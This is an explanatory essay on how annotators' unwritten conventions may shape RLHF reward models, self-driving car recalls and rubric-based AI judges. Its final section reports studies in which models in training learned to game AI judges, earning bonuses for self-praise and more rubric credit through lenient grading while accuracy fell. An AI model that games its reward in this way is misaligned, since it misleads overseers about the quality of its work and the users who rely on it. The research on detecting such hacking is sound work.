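People sometimes contradict their own earlier ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which has ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the ratings differed by at least that much in 36% of 673 cases.

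The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points over all cases. For that average to be correct, the inconsistent fifth of cases would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, but the exact repeats among them differed by an average of 35.

In 44 cases, the same person gave clearly different ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion, and in 14 had made up a preference on the spot. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as a misunderstood task, and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend on the researchers' reading of each case. For example, a consistent rule could have produced all three ratings of the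 greeting if the person was comparing it with other answers on the screen.

The PluriHarms test used prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of these cases, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. The scale itself may explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators could simply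 mean keeping the strict ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers test annotators by repeating, rewording and reordering questions, then exclude or discount answers that don't reflect a stable preference. They leave open whether this would produce better reward models. The tests would also miss many annotation conventions, as the researchers partly acknowledge. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass these tests because each is consistent.

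### More than one acceptable answer

Annotators may also seem to disagree because the question forces them to choose. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so a person could reasonably accept either date.

Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians and assigned three of them to each of 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt came with three answers, and participants could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers argue that picking a single winner would hide this support for the other answers.

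The 79% figure doesn't show that participants shared a view. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons, however, suggest that they weren't choosing at random.

A standard reward model scores every answer, not only the winner, and ideal training does not change the relative likelihood of two answers with equal scores. The loss that Chua and colleagues describe becomes serious when the scores differ and the penalty for drifting is weak. They did not train a reward model or a chatbot, and they have not tested their recommendation that training should preserve every valid interpretation.

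### Does disagreement average out?

The usual defence of combining labels is that errors cancel out in a large dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they can if the random part of people's judgments is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. A standard reward model will then generally rank answers by their average value, and more labels will bring the ranking closer to the truth.

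An experiment with InstructGPT's annotators gives this view some support. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. If most annotators had followed strong private rules, the second figure should have been much lower. But like OpenAI's comparison with outside annotators, this test can't detect a rule that all the groups shared.

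The best evidence against the noise theory is the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. Better guidelines can't stop people from misclicking or getting tired, so most of the original disagreement must have come from the lack of a common rule. But the experiment covered only one controversial concept, and annotators who check whether code runs probably have less room for private rules.

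Some differences also follow people's experience. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that researchers too often treat disagreement as error. One of its examples is a study of Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago. Members of the community labelled more posts as aggressive than students did, a difference that hiring more students would not have corrected.

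The same review suggests that agreement figures can be too high. Annotators in several studies reported that they could lose pay for departing from the expected answer, which gives them a reason to give that answer even when they disagree with it.

Stress could also bias labels without anyone following a rule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit to look for this bias but does not measure it. The effects would average out if stress pushed different people in different directions, but if it pushed most people the same way, collecting more labels would not remove the bias, even if annotators never influenced one another. According to the paper, most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much less from people who rank chatbot answers.

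Disagreement in preference data probably has a mix of causes, with annotators' rules and tastes mattering more for style, safety and values than for plain errors. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. As in the list example, it would help to have the same annotators repeat comparisons, ideally after a delay and with the order of the answers shuffled. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed about 27% of the time, so if they had reversed their own choices only 5% of the time, most of the disagreement would have come from lasting differences between them.

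A lasting difference between annotators could still come from personal taste or from a different reading of the instructions. To tell which, researchers could clarify the disputed point for half of the annotators and see whether the disagreement disappears. They would also need a record of which version of the guidelines applied to each label. Such data cost more to collect, and OpenAI collected only one annotator's judgment for most comparisons to save money.

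## Do autonomous vehicle recalls trace back to labelling conventions?

No public evidence links a recall of self-driving cars to an annotation convention. Recall filings do show some of the scores, categories and priorities in the driving software, and a convention could have produced some of them. But in seven filings made between 2022 and 2026, neither Waymo nor Tesla mentions annotators, labels or training data. Recall filings from other companies, such as Cruise and Zoox, might contain more detail.

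The evidence about labelling itself is better, and most of it comes from people who annotated driving videos for Tesla. But nobody has connected the instructions they received to a recall.

### What a recall filing must disclose

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires the manufacturer to provide a list of the vehicles that may have the defect, a description of the defect and its risks, a chronology of the events that led to the finding, and a plan for fixing the defect, but it has no separate item for the cause.

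NHTSA's *Address for submitting required reports and other information* requires manufacturers to use the agency's templates, and the reports that Waymo and Tesla filed have a heading for a description of the cause. An older form, the *Safety Defect and Noncompliance Report for Equipment*, also included an instruction to describe the cause. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", under the cause heading in two filings from 2024 and left it blank in three from 2025 and 2026.

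An empty field in a recall report doesn't mean that Waymo was hiding a labelling problem, because a company could meet all the reporting requirements without anyone looking at its labelling guidelines. The reports exist mainly so that owners learn about a defect and get it fixed, and Waymo owns all the cars it recalled. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification and Reporting* estimates that the agency receives 976 recall reports a year. The agency expects the 17 largest carmakers to spend 40 hours on each report and other manufacturers to spend four. Manufacturers can also ask it to keep business information confidential.

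### A low damage score for a utility pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
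- The perception system, which detects and identifies objects, had given the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let a car brake for a concrete post but drive over a plastic bag. If so, the car had detected the pole but treated it as safe to hit.

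An annotation convention could have produced that score. For example, annotators might have sorted objects into solid and harmless ones, and habitually put thin upright objects in the harmless group. But engineers might instead have set a score for each type of object by hand, or a model might have learned the scores from simulated collisions or misclassified this pole as something softer. Waymo's description fits all of these explanations.

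Waymo updated the software to improve how its cars respond to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", and added the missing road edges to its maps. This remedy doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because the software update could have involved relabelling thousands of pictures or changing one number in a table.

The recall covered 672 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the low score may have been in use for two years before a car hit a pole. It counts as a hidden objective, even in the weak sense, only if nobody at Waymo had specified it.

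### School buses as "priority vehicles"

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus, then drove past it while children could still be getting on or off.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. That makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but other vehicles should stay where they are when a school bus has its stop arm extended.

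Waymo reports that its cars began passing buses in this way only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that release, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle during these encounters. The older rule that school buses are priority vehicles seems to have caused no trouble until this change to a different part of the software. Someone testing the earlier version around school buses might have found nothing wrong.

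An annotation convention could stay hidden in the same way, but this rule probably wasn't one. Waymo writes that it "designed" the features, which suggests that the rule came from its engineers. Annotators may have taught the software to recognise a school bus, but nothing in the filing suggests that they decided how a car should respond to one.

The first case Waymo knows of took place on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. By 17 November, Waymo had installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles that no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions.

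### Did the fix work?

NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency told Waymo that it would look for similar incidents.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

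The fix may still have made a difference. The faulty software was widely deployed for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query came almost a year after the fix. Even if cars passed buses much less often after the fix, most of the incidents could still fall in that longer period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and stresses that a query is not a finding.

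NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the later incidents. If the new software removed the conflict between the two rules, something else must have caused cars to pass the buses. A person was involved in at least one case.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the NTSB's preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix.

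A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car did.

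One wrong answer does not show a convention, because the worker in Michigan might answer a similar question differently. They may have clicked the wrong button, had a poor view of the bus or looked at an image taken at an unlucky moment. The question's wording also makes the answer ambiguous, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active.

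To find a convention, investigators would need many answers to the same question. For example, if remote workers regularly answered "No" when a bus was on the far side of the road, they might share a mistaken belief about when the law applies. If the wrong answers followed no pattern, slips or poor video would be more likely causes.

It isn't clear whether the worker was an annotator. If Waymo trains its software on such answers, the "No" becomes a label, and the software could learn to repeat the mistake. The NTSB does not report whether Waymo does this. The board is still investigating the incident and has not determined its cause.

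In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, offers a different possible explanation for the trouble with school buses. He says that a system trained end to end, meaning one that learns to drive from examples with few hand-written rules, is likely to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. For instance, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim this caused the incidents, and Waymo's own account of the recall describes a conflict between rules.

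Koopman also thinks most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses have cameras that catch passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone has to see the robotaxi pass a bus. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how each city detects them.

### Trucks, floods and traffic cones

Three other Waymo recalls show how much the company's disclosures vary. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars may have hit it because their software wrongly predicted how it would move.

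Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car identified the water as possibly impassable and slowed down, but drove on.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo writes that the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" other dangers on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the construction zone.

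The table shows which task seems to have gone wrong in each of the five Waymo recalls, judging by the company's descriptions.

| Recall | What Waymo disclosed | Task that seems to have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, 2024 | The software may have wrongly predicted the truck's motion | Predicting movement |
| Utility pole, 2024 | The pole had a low damage score, and the map lacked a road edge | Assessing an object, mapping |
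| School buses, 2025 | Cars tried not to impede priority vehicles after a change to prediction | Predicting intentions, choosing between rules |
| Flooded lanes, 2026 | Cars could detect the water but not stop | Choosing a response |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Cars put other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Choosing between hazards, recognising a scene |

Human labels are most likely to matter where software has to recognise or assess something, as with the pole and the construction zones. They are less likely to explain a bad prediction of movement, because developers can train a prediction model on recordings of traffic. The recordings show what each vehicle did next, so no annotator has to judge it. Labels could still affect predictions indirectly. If annotators had always marked a tow truck and its load as one vehicle, for example, a model might predict that the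 two would move together. Waymo doesn't say whether anything like this happened.

The flooded lane was probably not a labelling problem, because the car had detected the danger and its error was in the choice of response. Waymo doesn't explain how a person or training process determined the level of risk that justified a full stop on a faster road.

The "and/or" in the construction-zone filing leaves it unclear whether the cars failed to recognise construction zones, recognised them but entered to avoid something else, or did both at different times. The first problem might need better training examples, while the second needs different priorities. Waymo's remedy was meant to improve both recognition and priorities.

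The timing of that filing also suggests Waymo knew more than it published. In May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address "the root causes". It first reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. By 2 July, it presumably had an explanation it considered good enough to act on, but the version of the report with that date still has nothing under the heading for the cause.

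NHTSA asks for missing information when the regulation requires it. After the recall over flooded lanes, NHTSA told Waymo, which was still developing the remedy, to submit an amended report describing it.

### The rolling stop that Tesla designed

Of the seven filings, only Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) has an entry under the heading for the cause. Tesla wrote there that the "rolling stop" function in some of its cars "is designed to allow" a car through an all-way stop without halting if it meets seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with good visibility and no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the intersection also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

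Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the rolling-stop function was part of an "Assertive" driving mode that drivers had to choose, and that it appeared to break state laws requiring a complete stop. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* confirms that a software update introduced the function. The update was released in October 2020, and the function remained available until January 2022, when Tesla decided, after two meetings with NHTSA, to disable it in 53,822 cars.

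Tesla deliberately built its software to roll through stop signs and could turn the behaviour off. Someone who had seen only the cars might plausibly have blamed annotators, supposing that they had marked videos of human drivers doing the same thing as acceptable and so taught the habit to the software. Before attributing a humanlike habit to annotators, an auditor should check whether the developer chose it.

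Tesla disclosed much less in its next large recall of the same software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 vehicles that might "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in four situations, including crossing some intersections late in a yellow light and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla entered "NR" for the cause and said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

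The mention of customs is relevant because local driving customs are often unwritten, and an annotator could easily apply them when labelling. But Tesla does not say whether its engineers programmed these manoeuvres, as they did the rolling stop, or whether the software learned them from drivers or labels.

### What Tesla's annotators say they were told

In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video from customers' cars. Seven described a relaxed attitude to traffic rules. According to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*, some said Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs, so they would not train the software to obey those signs.

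InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* quotes a former worker who thought the idea was to make the car drive like a human and not like "a robot that's just following the rules".

Tesla's reported instruction to leave some signs unmarked is the most direct evidence of an undocumented convention in self-driving cars. Like the instruction to Gemini's raters not to skip specialist prompts, it came from the employer, and the public learned of it only through the press. Neither account makes clear whether Tesla had put the instruction in writing. Someone who received the labels without knowing about the instruction might mistake an unmarked sign for an oversight.

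Such an instruction could affect how a car drives. Suppose annotators mark which signs apply to each lane, but leave out signs that forbid a right turn on red. Many intersections in the training data would then show the sign with no restriction labelled, and a model trained on them could learn to ignore it. Annotators who instead judge whether clips show good driving could teach the model the same thing by approving clips in which drivers turn right on red despite the sign.

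But the reports don't show that Tesla's software learned this. Nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without the instruction, or a count of how often Teslas turned illegally on red. Tesla could have made its cars obey the signs by other means, such as map data. None of the four situations in the 2023 recall involved a turn on red or a U-turn.

According to the same passage, annotators could meet clips from several countries in one batch and had to keep each region's traffic rules in mind. This might have led them to make up rules of their own. An annotator who was unsure whether a turn was legal in a particular place might well have applied the rule from home, though the workers quoted do not say that they did this.

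Reuters interviewed nine other former Tesla annotators, and five said that clips regularly showed Teslas speeding and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority (Carrier Management, 2026). If annotators saw that nobody acted on reports of speeding, they might stop making them, and speeding would then count as normal in the labels. The article does not report that this happened, and at least some of the speeding has a simpler explanation. Tesla chose to offer a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", just as it had chosen the rolling stop, and one worker said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after the mode was introduced.

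In the interviews, four former employees said Tesla managers often started new labelling projects in response to news reports or social media posts about the software's mistakes. After reports of Teslas failing to stop at railroad crossings, for example, annotators worked on railroad crossings. In Business Insider's earlier reporting, annotators said they were told to prioritize problems that affected Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, or people who posted videos of their drives. An unwritten rule about which clips to prioritize can shape a model even if annotators label every clip correctly, because the model may get fewer training examples of situations where its mistakes attract no publicity.

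Five of the workers also said that Tesla had teams working specifically on the software's difficulty in recognising school buses. Tesla and Waymo cars both drove past stopped school buses, but the companies seem to have seen the problem differently. Tesla assigned annotators to it, while Waymo described a conflict between two rules in its software. An outsider couldn't have told from videos of the cars which explanation applied.

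Reuters did not see the clips that the workers described, and Tesla did not answer detailed questions from Reuters. The workers in both investigations described their jobs from memory. Still, they had first-hand knowledge of the labelling, which the recall filings do not cover.

### The pedestrian Uber's software could not place

Investigators have looked much more closely at the categories in one fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona.

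The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

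The software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it started tracking her afresh, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The NTSB concluded that these changes had left the system "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019). With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a bicycle moving in front of the car, but it was too late to brake safely.

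Labelling could have contributed to this. A person pushing a bicycle is hard to label, and driving datasets differ on whether a bicycle and its rider are one object or two. If Uber's annotators had no rule for someone on foot with a bicycle, some might have chosen "pedestrian" and others "bicycle", and a model trained on their labels could switch between the two. If nearly all the labelled pedestrians were at crosswalks, the model might also have learned to recognize them only there.

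However, the NTSB attributed the failure to the system's design. The agency's summary and findings do not mention annotators. A labelling convention also wouldn't explain why the software discarded her earlier movements whenever it changed the category it had assigned her. If it had kept them, it might have detected that something was crossing the road, even without identifying what it was.

The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and its ineffective oversight of operators. The company had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. Even if someone traced the car's confused categories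 to a labelling convention, that convention would be one cause among several.

### What would tie a recall to annotators

The recalls support the claim that driving software can depend on scores, categories and priorities that outsiders learn about only after something has gone wrong, which is narrower than the claim about hidden annotation conventions. The utility pole case most plausibly traces back to labelling, because the perception system had misjudged an object. The school-bus rule is a weak candidate because Waymo says it designed the feature, and Tesla's rolling stop is not a candidate.

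An investigator testing the explanation for the pole would first need to know whether the damage score depended on human labels. If it did, they could check whether the guidelines covered poles and how annotators had treated them. The decisive test would be to correct those labels, retrain the perception system with nothing else changed, and see whether poles received a higher score. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with simple classifiers, but only Waymo has the data to run it here.

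Outsiders are unlikely to learn the result unless official investigators ask for it. Koopman argues that without the NTSB's inquiry into the school-bus incidents, Waymo would keep secret the lessons that could help other companies. He expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. That report and NHTSA's query could both explain why cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but neither agency has said publicly that it is examining how the training data was labelled.

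## What changes when rubrics and AI judges replace human ratings?

Developers who don't want a chatbot to learn annotators' unwritten rules can write their own rules in a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry points. They then have an AI judge score answers against the rubric. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human annotator. Anyone with access to the rubric can read and edit it. But someone still has to choose the criteria, the judge still has to interpret them, and a model in training can exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

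### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Working from a reference answer, the models produced 7 to 20 criteria per question and labelled each one "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was

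*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training then works much as in RLHF, with this number in place of a reward model's score.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind:

- Essential: tells the user to cool the burn under running water (1.0)
- Important: says when to see a doctor (0.7)
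- Optional: explains how long healing takes (0.3)
- Pitfall: avoids recommending harmful home remedies (0.9)

One answer covers only the running water and recommends nothing harmful, so it scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Another covers the first three points but also suggests putting butter on the burn. It scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69, and wins. If the pitfall had a weight of 1.1, the first answer would win by 0.68 to 0.65.

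Anyone can check this calculation, unlike the score from a reward model trained on preference pairs. But someone still had to choose the weight of 0.9 and decide to include healing time and leave out, say, pain relief. The judge also has to decide whether "see a doctor if you're worried" counts as saying when to see a doctor. If a rubric asks for an answer that is both complete and concise, the outcome depends on the weights and on how long an answer can get before the judge stops calling it concise.

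Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but it left no record of how the judge weighed the written criteria.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had used a related method in 2024 to replace human safety ratings. Mu and colleagues took a written policy on unsafe requests and broke it into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology". A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. A weighted sum of these estimates was then added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings:

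*R*(*p*, *c*) = *R*ₕ(*p*, *c*) + *w*₁φ₁(*p*, *c*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*p*, *c*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *c* is the answer, *R*ₕ is the helpfulness score, and each φ is the probability of one proposition or of a combination such as "ideal refusal".

The researchers used a program to set the weights. For each prompt, they generated four answers of known quality. If the model should refuse, for example, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with forbidden content. The program adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, every better answer outscored every worse one by at least one point.

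To teach the language model what the propositions meant, the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and reworded its prompts until its verdicts matched their labels more closely. The largest model they tried got 93.6% of the verdicts right, and the smallest 43.8%.

They then compared three chatbots. F1 combines the first two columns of the table and is high only if both are high.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
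|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based chatbot beat the human-feedback baseline by 5.4 points, but a chatbot trained only on helpfulness, with no safety ratings, beat it by 4.1. The 1.3-point gap between the two chatbots is close to the margin of error. The rules made a clearer difference on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user prompts. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, passed 95% of the rule-based chatbot's answers and 86% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers.

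This method moved judgment from annotators to researchers. For example, one proposition covers language that "criticizes the user's request", and it isn't obvious whether "I can't help, because someone could get hurt" counts. The researchers had to settle such cases in their 518 labels. Members of the same team also judged the answers behind the table, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Some of the rule-based chatbot's lead may come from this overlap, because it had learned from a judge tuned to the researchers' reading of the policy, while the human-feedback chatbot had learned from the annotators' reading.

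The researchers knew the policy well and published their final prompts, so outsiders can examine their interpretation of it more easily than that of a large, anonymous workforce. But the formula still includes a reward model trained on human helpfulness ratings, and with it any conventions the raters followed.

### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known rubric written by experts. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the chatbot's reply to each one.

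AI judges apply such criteria about as consistently as people do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect and a judge can't do well by marking every criterion as met. The researchers describe these scores as within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench and a similar benchmark. An AI judge can therefore reasonably stand in for one more human grader, but the comparison also shows that experts applying the same written criterion often disagree.

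Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a language model worked about as well for training as physicians' rubrics, as long as the language model had reference answers to work from. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on the language model's rubrics scored 35.9%. When the language model wrote its rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Models trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings, with no rubric, scored 23.9%.

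In the main experiment, training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% over training with ratings made without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is harder to explain that way.

### How models exploit the judge

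In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in the judging to study its effect. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a feature the rubric didn't ask for. The features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. The researchers tested each on two datasets.

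The model in training, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Its total reward kept rising while its score on the rubric levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model took much longer to exploit some bonuses than others. On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words after 116 training steps, and the bonus for self-praise after 478. It tended to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers suspect that in the two runs where the model never exploited the bonus, the feature was too rare in its answers for training to reinforce.

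The experiment shows fairly directly that an unstated rule in an AI judge can become a hidden objective in the weak sense. But the planted preference was strong, because the bonus was 0.5 and the researchers counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5.

Mahmoud and colleagues also studied preferences that nobody had introduced deliberately. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and had the three stronger models regrade its answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits early in training and 65% later on. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

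In 36% of the rejected credits, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had given credit for something the answer left unstated, and in the other 29%, it had accepted content that was only loosely related. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

These mistakes resemble an undocumented convention, because the judges were lenient in the same few ways throughout training. The first kind violated their written instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Someone who read the rubric and the judge's prompt would have misunderstood what training rewarded.

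The choice of judge also affected the finished model. When the three stronger models judged answers to medical questions without a rubric, they rated the answers lower after training with either judge, but the drop was less than half as large with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. The judge is the likely cause because the researchers used the same questions, rubrics and settings for both models, although they trained each model only once.

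### How models exploit gaps in the rubric

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves something important out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

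On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench has the same imbalance to a lesser degree, at 76.1% and 22.5%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy a safety criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a standard disclaimer, without any reasoning about safety.

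The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights and retraining. They also didn't ask people which answers were better, so "overall quality" depends on how the three AI judges interpreted it. However, Wang and colleagues note that AI judges often favour long answers, which makes these judges' preference for the shorter ones more significant.

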